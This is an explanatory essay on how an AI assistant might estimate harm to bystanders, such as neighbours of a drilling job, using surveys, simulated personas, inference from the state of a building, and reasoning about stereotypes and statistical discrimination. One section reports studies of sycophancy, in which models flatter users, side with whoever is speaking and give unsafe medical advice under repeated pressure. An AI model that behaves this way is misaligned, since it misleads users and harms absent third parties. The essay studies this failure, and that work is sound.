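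Suppose the total variance is 1, with 0.015 between groups and 0.985 within them. If a model makes the gap between groups four times as wide, the variance between them rises sixteenfold, to 0.24. If it also halves the spread within each group, the variance within groups falls to about 0.25. The groups then explain 49 per cent of the variance, up from 1.5 per cent. In the drilling example, such a model might have every simulated nurse object to the early start and every simulated pensioner accept it, even though many nurses work days and many pensioners are ill.

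### Why a better assistant can be a worse stand-in

Some recent evidence suggests that these problems are not fading as models improve. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in a large collection of behavioural experiments and finds that post-training consistently makes models less like people, across model families and sizes. Adding information about the participant to the prompt didn't improve predictions of individuals.

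*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Three frontier models distorted the distribution of human answers more than a less capable base model did, and in one experiment all three gave the same answer every time within each condition. Chiron, a model trained on human behaviour, had an error of 0.076 in its distributions, against 0.125 to 0.164 for the others. An assistant that serves its user well may therefore simulate other people poorly, and a developer who wants simulations should probably use a separate model.

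Training a model on human answers can make the spread of its predictions more realistic but its predictions about individuals worse. In the American mega-study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. According to Ahn and colleagues, it also recovered less than half as much of what was specific to each person as before. Park and colleagues did better at predicting individuals, reaching 75.2 per cent, but they trained their model on other people's answers to the same questions it had to predict. With demographics alone, the same training gave 62.2 per cent.

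*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) finds that models understate how much well-being varies, but mostly get right which socioeconomic groups vary more than others. Rescaling the answers doesn't recover the true amount of variation. If simulated neighbours near a hospital disagree more than those elsewhere, the assistant would learn most by asking real people near the hospital, but it can't tell from the simulation what they will say.

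### Practising on a thousand personas

Developers can also use simulated people to train an assistant before it has any users. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, did this for an assistant that offers help unprompted, such as a reminder while someone is cooking. They drew 1,000 personas from a synthetic dataset based on American census statistics and gave each a week of activities. GPT-4.1 played each persona and described what that persona would want at each point where the assistant might step in. The descriptions covered timing, priorities, autonomy, communication style and adaptation to the setting. One persona might want delivery notices only after six, and another might insist on approving any purchase over $50.

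A small model that can run on a phone learned from these records. It then adapted to each actual user based on whether she accepted, rejected or ignored a suggestion, and how satisfied she was with things like its timing. In a study with 30 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted over several sessions.

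This is decent evidence that simulated people can give an assistant a useful start with its users, but much weaker evidence about strangers. Xuan and colleagues checked that the personas covered a wide range of backgrounds and that their weeks resembled real ones. Cooking took up 14.1 per cent of the simulated time but 3 per cent in the comparison study, a gap they attribute partly to their focus on moments when an assistant could help. Neither check shows that a real person with the same background as a persona would want the same things. All thousand personas also rely on GPT-4.1's estimates of what people want. If GPT-4.1 underestimates how many people hate early noise, the error will recur in every persona, and adding another thousand won't reveal it.

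The real users could then correct what the personas got wrong, but a bystander never gets that chance. The list of things people care about might still apply to him. It is useful for an assistant to learn from simulated neighbours that timing and advance notice matter, even if it can't tell how many of the twelve would mind a start at seven.

### A procedure for using simulations

The evidence supports a limited use of simulated strangers, roughly in this order.

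1. **Look for human answers first.** If a survey has asked the question, the assistant should use the survey, with the corrections for small or skewed samples that any survey needs. A simulation is worth trying when nobody has asked. It should aim at a group's average or at a list of reasons why someone might mind, because a demographic description adds almost nothing to the prediction of one individual. Simulated neighbours could mention night shifts, sleeping babies and audiobook recordings, and the assistant could then look up how common each is.

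2. **Test it on nearby questions with known answers.** A developer could run the same prompts on surveys about barking dogs or late music, and compare the results with the average human answer, a demographic lookup table and the model without any description. The test questions should be new or unpublished. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a well-known bias toward default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one, presumably because the classic result was in their training data. Yet *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies controlled for such leakage.

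3. **Check the answers for signs of failure.** The clearest is a hundred personas who nearly all agree. It is also a bad sign if removing the descriptions barely changes the answers, or if one attribute, such as occupation, decides almost everything. Reordering the options should make no difference, but in an experiment that Kinzinger and Hartmann cite, GPT-4 picked whichever came first 63 per cent of the time. A developer should also watch for neighbours who are too reasonable. The twins in the mega-study tended to give more rational and more socially desirable answers than their humans, and were more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. People like that might well forgive a drill at seven.

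4. **Give the result the weight of a few real people.** Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of their twins was about as close to the true average as the average of ten people would be. Sampling more twins doesn't improve this much, because they share the same errors. Suppose the simulation puts the share of badly affected neighbours at 4 per cent, and the assistant counts that as ten observations. If the user then asks 20 people in similar buildings and 3 would be badly affected, shrinkage gives (0.4 + 3) / 30, or about 11.3 per cent. The expected loss rises from 37.40 to about 62 euros, and the builders come later. Ten may be too generous for a harm as rare as this one, since unusual people are the ones whom simulations miss most often.

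## Clues from the surroundings and from the user's account

Surveys and simulations describe neighbours in general. An assistant can also learn something about these twelve neighbours, even without a record of any of them, because the state of the building reflects what people have done there and the user talks about the people in it.

### What an unbroken vase shows

A vase that stands intact in a busy room probably matters to somebody, since otherwise someone would have knocked it over. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents an algorithm based on this idea, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. People easily forget to mention such wishes because their surroundings already satisfy them.

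The algorithm looks for the preferences that best explain the room. Let *s*₀ be its present state, and let θ be a candidate reward, which lists how much Alice likes or dislikes features such as broken vases and carpet underfoot. Then

p(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ p(*h* | θ)

where the sum covers every history *h* of states and actions that ends in *s*₀. In words, the probability of finding the room like this, if Alice had the preferences θ, is the total probability of all the ways she could have brought it about. The algorithm assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, so she usually does what serves θ, and it picks the θ that best explains *s*₀, after allowing for a prior. The robot then pursues a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one Alice specified.

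Some invented numbers show why the inference works. Suppose that someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 20 per cent chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, and someone who does care has a 1 per cent chance. The vase would survive ten crossings about 11 per cent of the time if she doesn't care and 90 per cent of the time if she does. An assistant that started at 50 per cent and found the vase intact after ten crossings should be 89 per cent confident that she cares. After a single crossing, it should be only 55 per cent confident.

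Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. In the room with the vase, it inferred that Alice dislikes broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase. It also inferred a slight liking for carpets, because most routes to her goal crossed one. In another room, a toy train ran along a track. The algorithm inferred that a broken train is bad but that the train's position doesn't matter, so the robot let it run. A robot that penalised any change from the observed state broke the train at once to stop it moving.

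The algorithm can also infer tasks that nobody has mentioned. In one example, the robot had no instructions, and there were two apples in a basket beside some apple trees. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples, and the robot picked more. In a room where one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, the algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run, and the robot used the remaining battery to keep it going. The algorithm also inferred that she didn't want batteries, because using one up to power a train looks much the same as getting rid of it.

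The algorithm failed when the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Every sensible path from her starting point missed the vase, so it would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm inferred a weight close to zero on broken vases, and the robot broke the vase. When the researchers withheld Alice's starting point and the algorithm treated every position as equally likely, some of the possible histories ran past the vase. The intact vase then counted as evidence that she cared about it, even though she had never taken those walks, and the robot avoided it.

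### Quiet Saturdays

In the drilling example, a quiet Saturday morning corresponds to the intact vase. Suppose old notices in the hall announce eight building jobs over five years, none starting before nine. This suggests that people there avoid early starts, but only if they could have chosen one. If no builder in the city arrives before nine, the late starts are no evidence about the neighbours. The quiet mornings are also no evidence if nobody in the building has ever had a wall drilled, as with the vase that Alice never went near.

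The inference also depends on how long the person is assumed to have been acting. In the gridworlds, assuming too short a time left the algorithm's estimate of Alice's preferences uncertain. With too long a time, the algorithm still learned what to avoid, but it inferred that she had little interest in apples, since she had picked only two in 100 steps. Overestimating is therefore the safer error for an assistant concerned with bystanders, because the assistant mostly needs to know what not to disturb.

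Some wishes leave no trace because nobody had to do anything to satisfy them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. A neighbour may likewise depend on the morning light in her kitchen without having done anything to protect it.

The original algorithm has to know how its world works so that it can separate what people did from what would have happened anyway. A programmer also has to list the features that might matter, and the algorithm considers every possible history, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces much of this with neural networks. One network learns the features, and two others learn to guess the person's last action and the state that preceded it. By repeating these guesses, the method simulates a likely past. It then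 simulates what someone with the currently assumed preferences would have done from the same starting point, and adjusts the preferences to bring the two simulations closer together. If the method assumes that Alice wants the vase broken, she breaks it in the forward simulation. The real vase is whole, so the method lowers the assumed reward for breaking it.

From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method learned to balance fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. Other results were mixed. Given one snapshot of a cheetah running backwards, the method scored about 5,700, while a cruder method of just keeping the world similar to the snapshot scored about 12,400. On balancing a pendulum, where the maximum was 1,000, the new method scored 303 and the cruder one 6. The new method still needs a simulator of the environment, and Lindner and colleagues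 found the backward models hard to train.

Nobody has a simulator for a staircase with twelve households. An assistant built on a language model could still reason informally about what people must have done for the hall to look as it does, but it would rely on its general knowledge of how people live, which has all the same gaps as simulated neighbours.

### Who arranged the building

Alice is the only person in her gridworld, so the room reflects only her wishes. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic setting many people shape the surroundings at once while constraining each other, whereas their model attributes the result to one person.

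This gap is more than technical because some people have far more power than others to arrange a shared place. Suppose a landlord who lives elsewhere owns eight of the twelve flats in a building and has renovated four of them over the years, with work always starting at seven in the morning. The tenants never complained because they were afraid of losing their leases. An algorithm that treats this history as everyone's joint choice would infer that people in the building don't mind early drilling, when the history only shows that the landlord doesn't mind it.

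The assistant could avoid the mistake with the same formula if it knew about the leases. If the tenants couldn't have stopped the drilling, the history is equally probable whether they hated it or didn't mind it, so the assistant should leave its estimate of their wishes unchanged. But the assistant then needs to know who could have changed what, and how hard that would have been, which it can seldom tell from the hall.

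People also put up with things when nobody is forcing them to. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so its state doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. Similarly, a neighbour who has never complained about noise may have decided that complaining wasn't worth the bad feeling. Those who minded most may have moved out. If a night worker left last year because of the drilling, the remaining neighbours may be more tolerant than average, but an assistant that therefore drills early helps keep people like her from living there.

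Shah and colleagues note that a reward inferred from the surroundings will usually favour keeping things as they are. That is sensible when the alternative is breaking a vase, but it would also favour keeping a heavy front door that a neighbour in a wheelchair can't open.

Better evidence comes from people with little power who have made an effort to change something. A tenant who sticks felt on the stairwell door so that it closes quietly has spent time and money on a problem that the landlord ignored. People who don't mind noise rarely do this, so the assistant should think it noticeably more likely that noise affects her badly. The assistant is more likely to hear about the felt from the user than to see it, because seeing it would require a camera, which raises legal questions.

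### "No one will mind"

Suppose the user writes, "Book them for seven, no one will mind." She may well be right, since she has lived there for years and knows who comes home late. But she also saves 60 euros if the assistant believes her. The assistant can use Bayesian updating to weigh her statement, as it did with the note asking couriers not to ring before noon.

If each neighbour has a 10 per cent chance of being badly affected, the probability that at most one of them is, which makes the early start acceptable, is about 66 per cent. Suppose that users say no one will mind 90 per cent of the time when the harm is below the saving, and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't. The probability then becomes

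(0.66 × 0.9) / (0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.6) = 0.594 / 0.798

or about 74 per cent. Her assurance adds only 8 points, because users who are wrong give it so readily. The expected loss for the building falls from 57.60 to about 53.20 euros.

The opposite statement would be much stronger evidence. Suppose users say that somebody might mind 10 per cent of the time when the early start is acceptable and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. Hearing this should cut the probability that the early start is acceptable from 66 to 33 per cent and raise the expected loss to about 75 euros. A user's statement deserves more weight when it goes against their own interest.

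The assistant shouldn't ignore the assurance, though, because weak evidence can change the decision in a close case. If it had started from the 12 per cent share for adults in the city, the expected loss would have been 64.30 euros, and the same assurance would have reduced it to about 59.20, just enough to justify seven o'clock.

A more specific claim can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the user says she has asked all twelve neighbours and they agreed, and that 30 per cent of users would say this when the early start is acceptable but only 2 per cent when it isn't. The probability that it is acceptable would rise from 66 to about 97 per cent. Repeating a vague claim adds almost nothing. An assistant that treated "no one will mind" as fresh evidence each time would be 91 per cent confident after hearing it four times, although the user had learned nothing new.

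These percentages are invented, but a developer could estimate real ones by asking users to predict their neighbours' reactions to building work and then surveying the neighbours.

### How assistants treat one-sided accounts

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and finds that the way assistants handle context, authority and action often remains organised around a single user, even when other people are involved. Such assistants are probably not good at discounting what that user says about everyone else.

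In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. Like the models, the forum's readers had heard only the poster's side, so a one-sided account often contains enough to cast doubt on the person giving it.

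Flattering the user also affects the absent person. In an experiment with 800 people who discussed a real conflict with an AI model, those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The flattering version was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Participants rated its answers as better, so a developer who trains on user ratings may make the problem worse.

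*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a check that gives a model the same conflict from each side. A model that tells each party they are not at fault is siding with whoever is speaking. A developer could test an assistant the same way by having the neighbour ask whether drilling at seven is acceptable.

Newer models seem to do better, at least by one developer's own measure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports excessive agreement in 9 per cent of personal guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. A common form was agreeing outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In a test on difficult past conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed excessively about half as often in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6. Another Claude model did the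 grading, and Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the improvement came from its new training data.

Repetition seems to sway models more than it should. Anthropic found excessive agreement in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of the others. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in simulated medical conversations, where a caregiver asked for advice about an older parent, a child or an animal. In some conversations, the caregiver kept asking for a worse treatment while the medical facts stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1 per cent of these at its first reply, 42.0 per cent by its second and 70.2 per cent by its fifth, counting only cases it had answered appropriately when the caregiver expressed no preference. With neutral follow-up questions, it gave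 inappropriate advice in only 19.3 per cent.

Across six models, the caregiver's preference added between 10.0 and 51.1 percentage points to the failure rate. An automatic judge scored the conversations, and the caregiver in them never gives in. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample also saw more failures when the caregiver had a preference, but the increase was less than half the judge's for the same conversations.

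Mishra and colleagues also compared cases where an older patient asked for the worse treatment with cases where the patient's adult child did. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when the patient asked and by 33.4 points when the child asked, a difference that could easily be chance. The models gave way about as readily when somebody else would bear the consequences. When the child asked, the models suggested finding out what the patient wanted in only 12.6 per cent of the first inappropriate replies, and in only 17.5 per cent of the final replies where the advice had stayed appropriate.

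Telling the model to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, it reduced failures from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1 to 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An assistant given a similar instruction about neighbours would probably still give in too often to a user who kept insisting.

Assistants can also help without relying on the user's claim. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) define an assistant's trust as acting on a claim it can't verify, and they distinguish distrust from refusal. They made six models rely more or less on such claims by adjusting the models' internal activations. How much an assistant should rely on them is a separate question, but a less trusting assistant could still book the builders, choosing nine o'clock unless the user says she has asked the neighbours.

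The assistant could also keep what the user reported separate from what it inferred, as Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) recommend in *What Did They Mean?* They asked three models from early 2025 to interpret ambiguous behaviour, such as a supervisor turning cold, and only 9 of 72 answers left the interpretation open. The study was small, and one researcher coded the answers, but the advice is sound, especially for an assistant with a memory. "The user expects no complaints about drilling at seven" is an accurate note. If the assistant instead stores "the neighbours don't mind noise", it may rely on that when the user asks it to plan a party.

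## When a group estimate becomes a stereotype

An assistant makes a group estimate when, because a neighbour lives near a hospital, it gives him a 20 per cent chance of being badly affected by noise. If it then stores "the man upstairs can't stand noise", it is stereotyping him, which means treating a generalisation about a group as if it settled what one member wants. Some philosophers use the word more broadly. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, counts any judgment of a person by real or apparent group membership as stereotyping, and asks which of these judgments are wrong.

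Better data can correct group estimates that are false, but people may have good reason to object even to accurate ones.

### Errors of fact

The simplest factual error is getting the base rate wrong, meaning the share of a group that has some trait. If an assistant believes that early drilling badly affects 30 per cent of students when the true figure is 10, it will estimate the loss in a building of twelve students at about 125 euros instead of 57.60. A base rate can also be out of date. More people work from home now than in 2019, so a survey from that year would probably understate how many people are at home at eleven on a Monday and make drilling at that hour look more harmless than it is.

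Even with correct and current averages, an assistant can go wrong by ignoring how much people within a group differ. Suppose sensitivity to noise follows a bell curve in two equally large groups, with average scores of 4 and 6 and a standard deviation of 4 in each. (Someone who rather likes a noisy building can score below zero.) Each group's average is 1 point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between groups is 1. The variance within them is 4², or 16. Group membership therefore explains

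1 / (1 + 16) ≈ 6 per cent

of the variation. If we pick one person at random from each group, their scores differ by 2 points on average, but that difference has a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7. The member of the less sensitive group is the more sensitive of the pair about 36 per cent of the time.

A small difference in averages can matter a good deal at the extremes. If "badly affected" means a score above 10, it describes 6.7 per cent of the less sensitive group and 15.9 per cent of the more sensitive one. A 7 a.m. start would cost twelve neighbours from the less sensitive group about 46 euros and twelve from the other group about 77, so group membership changes the right starting time. Yet 84 per cent of the more sensitive group are not badly affected, and almost 30 per cent of all badly affected people belong to the less sensitive group. A statistic that is useful for a whole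 building can therefore be a poor guide to any one resident.

People tend to exaggerate such differences. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a model by Bordalo and co-authors in which people give too much weight to whatever distinguishes a group. They measure how representative a trait is by

share of the group with the trait / share of the other group with the trait

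In the more sensitive group, this ratio is about 2.4 for being badly affected and 0.9 for not being badly affected. One simple way of overweighting is to multiply each share by its ratio. Someone who did this would conclude that 33 per cent of the more sensitive group and under 3 per cent of the other are badly affected, a gap of about 31 points when the true gap is 9. Language models that simulate survey respondents can exaggerate group differences in a similar way.

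### When the average is accurate

Economists have mostly studied accurate group estimates in hiring. In Gary Becker's theory from 1957, employers discriminate because they dislike a group. Edmund Phelps showed in 1972 that employers without any such dislike may still treat people differently, which economists call statistical discrimination. An employer sees an imperfect sign of an applicant's ability, such as a test score, and combines it with the average for the applicant's group. Applied to noise, if the evidence about a neighbour points to a sensitivity of θ, the formula is

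estimate = (σ² × θ + σₑ² × μ) / (σ² + σₑ²)

where μ is the group's average, σ² is the variance within the group, and σₑ² is the variance of the errors in the evidence. This is shrinkage applied to one person.

Suppose the same evidence points to a score of 8 for two neighbours, one from each group. If the error variance is 16, the assistant estimates 6 for one and 7 for the other. If the error variance is 4, it estimates 7.2 and 7.6. The gap due to group membership falls from 2 points with no evidence to 1 and then to 0.4 as the evidence improves.

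Groups with the same average can also fare differently if the assistant understands one of them less well. Suppose both groups average 5, but members of a minority write in a language that the assistant often misreads, so its error variance is 16 for them and 4 for everyone else. If it sends a warning about building work to anyone whose estimated score is above 8, it will warn about 20 per cent of the majority and 14 per cent of the minority. Its average estimate is correct for both groups, but weaker evidence leaves fewer of the minority's estimates far from the average, so fewer of them pass the cut-off. Onuchic explains that Aigner and Cain made a similar point about wages in 1977, showing that unequal evidence leads to unequal average pay if wages don't rise in a straight line with estimated ability.

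The usual defence of statistical discrimination is that using accurate averages leads to fewer mistakes than ignoring them. But using them harms some people whom the averages don't describe. *Differences that make a difference* mentions a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children, and who may ask an employer not to judge her by her group, even though the employer is right about women on average.

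Kenneth Arrow's 1973 objection also undermines the claim that using accurate averages is efficient. If employers expect a group to lack skills, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train. In a later model by Coate and Loury, two groups that start out equally able can end up with different levels of skill, each confirming what employers expected. Employers and the less skilled group would both be better off if employers expected more of that group. *Field Experiments on Discrimination* concludes that a stereotype that is valid today may result from earlier hostility.

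### The demand to treat people as individuals

The common objection that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals would, taken literally, rule out nearly all thinking about strangers. Beeghly describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and expects help from someone in an official-looking uniform. The child judges a stranger by apparent group membership, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

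Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition avoids this problem. He holds that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we take into account all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not. An assistant can use a survey and still meet this standard, as long as it also considers the note on the neighbour's door.

Benjamin Eidelson bases the demand to treat people as individuals on respect for their autonomy. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) argues that this demand doesn't require us to avoid generalisations. In the later version that Beeghly quotes, it has two conditions. We must give reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how a person has exercised her autonomy in shaping her life, and we must not judge her choices in a way that disparages her ability to make them. Beeghly illustrates the second condition with a guest who expects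 a woman at a party to pick up a baby. He disparages her autonomy if he thinks biology compels women to love babies, even if she does love them. If he thinks only that women tend to love babies, he leaves room for her to choose otherwise.

Beeghly's strongest counterexample is a man on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and thinks of the protesters as degenerate paedophiles. He grew up in a closed sect and can't get off the bus, so better information about the protesters may not be reasonably available to him. He may also believe that they chose freely but badly. He can therefore satisfy both definitions of treating people as individuals, although he plainly wrongs the protesters. Beeghly adds that someone can fail to use all the available information about a cup without wronging the cup, so Lippert-Rasmussen's definition doesn't explain why people are owed more. She concludes that failing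 to treat someone as an individual is only sometimes wrong, and then because of a deeper wrong such as disrespect.

This seems right, and it applies to software too. An assistant could consult every source it has and still produce an insulting estimate because of what its training text contained about a group. Lippert-Rasmussen's standard is still a useful check on laziness, since an assistant can look things up with very little effort. But that also makes a great deal "reasonably available" to it, so a developer who adopted the standard without limits would be telling the assistant to investigate all twelve neighbours.

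### Whether a belief can wrong someone

In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) defend the more radical idea that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, not only by what we do. They point to the hurt we feel when people we love believe the worst about us, as when a partner wrongly concludes that we have been drinking.

The hard case is a belief that fits the evidence. Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, discusses the supposedly rational racist, whose beliefs an unjust world seems to justify. For example, a guest at a club where nearly all the Black people present are waiters may take a Black member for a waiter. The guess was likely to be right and the guest may bear no ill will, so neither irrationality nor malice explains the wrong. Basu thinks we must therefore take seriously the possibility that the belief itself wrongs the member.

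Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, agree that beliefs can wrong people but find it puzzling. Moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for or against holding it. If the evidence already counts against the belief, moral considerations seem to add nothing. *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* accepts that people take offence at beliefs and apologise for them, but argues that a belief wrongs someone only because something else does, such as the way the believer gathered evidence. On this view, the guest at the club may wrong the member by asking him for a drink, but not by silently expecting him to be a waiter.

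In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) distinguishes two ways morality might bear on belief. It might affect whether a belief is justified, or it might matter because beliefs are part of our relationships with each other. The second idea hardly applies to an assistant and a stranger, who have no relationship, and it is doubtful whether a number in a software system is a belief in the relevant sense.

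The idea about justification is easier to apply. An assistant should need more evidence to record something demeaning about a neighbour than to record that he has a bicycle. It should also store "a 20 per cent chance that he keeps Saturdays" instead of "he keeps Saturdays", because the probability shows that the question is still open to further evidence. A developer can adopt both rules without settling the philosophical dispute, since a careless verdict in an assistant's memory is likely to affect its later behaviour.

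### A surname on a doorbell

The neighbour who would pay 300 euros for a silent Saturday is a good test of these arguments. Moving the work to Monday costs the user 40 euros. If 1 per cent of people in the city keep Saturday as a day of rest, the expected loss from drilling that day is 3 euros for each of the 12 neighbours, or 36 euros in total, so Saturday is narrowly better. Now the assistant reads a surname on a doorbell that is common in a community where 20 per cent keep the day. The expected loss for that neighbour rises from 3 to 60 euros and the total for the building to 93, so the assistant books Monday, even though it thinks this neighbour probably doesn't keep the day. Any probability above about 2.3 per cent for this one neighbour would have led it to do the same.

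It matters a great deal that the assistant uses the guess to spare him, because a modest probability can justify taking care with someone but is a bad reason to exclude him. If the guess is wrong, the user has spent 40 euros for nothing, and he hears the drill on a different day. If the assistant instead used the guess to leave him off the guest list for a Saturday party, he would miss the party and never learn why.

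Good intentions don't remove every objection, however. Sparing him may inconvenience someone else, such as the woman upstairs who records audiobooks on Mondays. The method also misses observant neighbours whose surnames suggest nothing, including converts and people who took a spouse's name. If the assistant stores the guess, it will still be on file when the user plans her party. And if she asks why the builders are coming on Monday, an honest answer would reveal a guess about her neighbour's religion. He may have given up a lot to leave that religion, and Eidelson wants us to respect that kind of choice.

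*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) rejects inferring anyone's identity from a name, but allows researchers to draw conclusions about social groups and study how people perceive names. Eidelson is more permissive about inferences in general, arguing in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them.

The assistant can use the share of people in the neighbourhood who keep the Sabbath on Saturday instead of the surname, without guessing whether any particular household does. If that share is 3 per cent, the expected loss is 108 euros and Monday is better anyway. A notice in the hall would reach the convert as well. Data-protection law also treats religion as especially sensitive.

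### Treating everyone like the majority

An assistant that ignores groups altogether, as a developer worried about stereotypes may want, also harms some people. Suppose the more sensitive group in the earlier example makes up a tenth of the population instead of half. Early drilling would then badly affect 7.6 per cent of people overall, so the assistant would calculate an expected loss of about 50 euros and choose a 7 a.m. start. In a building where all twelve neighbours belong to the more sensitive group, the correct figure is 77 euros, but the assistant would still choose 7 a.m., which suits other people. Similarly, a city that bans building noise only on Sundays applies one rule to everybody, but that rule protects the majority's day of rest.

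In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 make the same assumption, that ignoring group differences is the ideal. Their own benchmarks include questions where a difference matters. In one, a clothing shop bans anything worn on the head, and the model has to decide which the shop may refuse, a job applicant's baseball cap or her hijab. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the correct answer is the cap.

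Each of their eight benchmarks has 1,000 questions where groups should get different answers and 1,000 where they shouldn't. Two scores measure opposite mistakes:

difference awareness = real differences recognised / all real differences

contextual awareness = real differences recognised / (real differences recognised + differences claimed where there are none)

Difference awareness is the share of real group differences that a model recognises, and a second measure is the share of the differences it reports that are real. A model that recognises 600 of 1,000 real differences and invents 200 others scores 0.6 on the first and 0.75 on the second. In late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these measures. Prompts that told models to avoid bias made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. For example, a model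 that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after such a prompt. Instructing an assistant not to stereotype may therefore lead it to ignore real differences and plan around the majority.

Half of these benchmarks test values instead of facts, and people can reasonably dispute some of the answers, such as the view that there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented.

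Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer a different explanation for the low scores. They suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they must recognise a difference and act on it in one step. They propose having the model first decide whether the situation calls for different treatment, then answer the question. In tests of ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value-based benchmarks, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. It is not a complete solution, because even giving models the correct answer to the first step did not always improve their final decisions. But an assistant could easily make a habit of asking whether religion bears on the choice of day before it chooses one.

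### Errors that nobody reports

Neighbours who complain usually do so to the user, so an assistant can mistake their silence for consent. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that early jobs badly affect a neighbour, then books five and hears nothing. If it assumes a badly affected neighbour's complaint would reach it after half of the jobs, it lowers that probability to about 0.3 per cent. If complaints would actually reach it after only 5 per cent of jobs, the probability should be 7.9 per cent.

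A lack of feedback can preserve a wrong belief. In a model by Komiyama and Noda that Onuchic describes, firms learn about applicants only from past hires. If they happen to underestimate a minority, they stop hiring its members and never get the data that would correct the mistake. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici show that the kind of feedback also matters. In jobs where only failures attract attention, such as night watchman, a firm keeps the worker it tried first until something goes wrong, so a tiny initial preference between two almost identical workers can decide both careers.

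An assistant that hears only complaints is in much the same position. If it has to send 6 a.m. deliveries past one of two buildings, it will pick the one where it thinks people are very slightly more tolerant. When nobody complains, it becomes more confident and never tries the other route. Every delivery then goes past the same building because of a difference that may not exist.

Acting on a wrong guess can also change people's behaviour in ways that make the guess look right. Neighbours whom builders wake every few weeks may buy earplugs and then seem tolerant. A group that nobody consults has little reason to read the notices in the hall, and its silence then looks like indifference. This is Arrow's self-fulfilling expectation, applied to the effort of speaking up instead of training.

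A record of individual behaviour can undo a wrong belief about a group, but an assistant has no such record for people who never interact with it. Onuchic reports an experiment by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg on a website where users rate each other's posts. Among users with no history, women's posts got lower ratings than men's, but among users with a run of good ratings, women's posts did better. Later raters probably suspected that earlier ones had been too harsh on women, so they took a woman's good record as stronger evidence.

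Komiyama and Noda find that subsidies for trying out neglected applicants can reduce the problem. It would be cruel for an assistant to drill at seven to see who suffers, but its developer can pay people to answer questions.

### Choosing attributes and checking the estimates

The best attributes explain why someone would mind. Night work, a sleeping baby, illness and a bedroom next to the wall all make early drilling worse for a neighbour, whereas ethnicity is at most correlated with them. A developer should check on recent data that an attribute improves predictions, and could also ask whether the user would be embarrassed to read the inference aloud to the neighbour.

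A direct cue should usually take priority over group membership. In the example with Phelps's formula, good evidence about the individual reduced the effect of the group to 0.4 points, which is hardly worth the risk of offence. Membership is more useful when there is no direct cue or when a decision covers many people. The assistant should also consider who is likely to leave cues. People who don't write the local language may put up fewer notes, so the assistant can infer less about them from a bare door.

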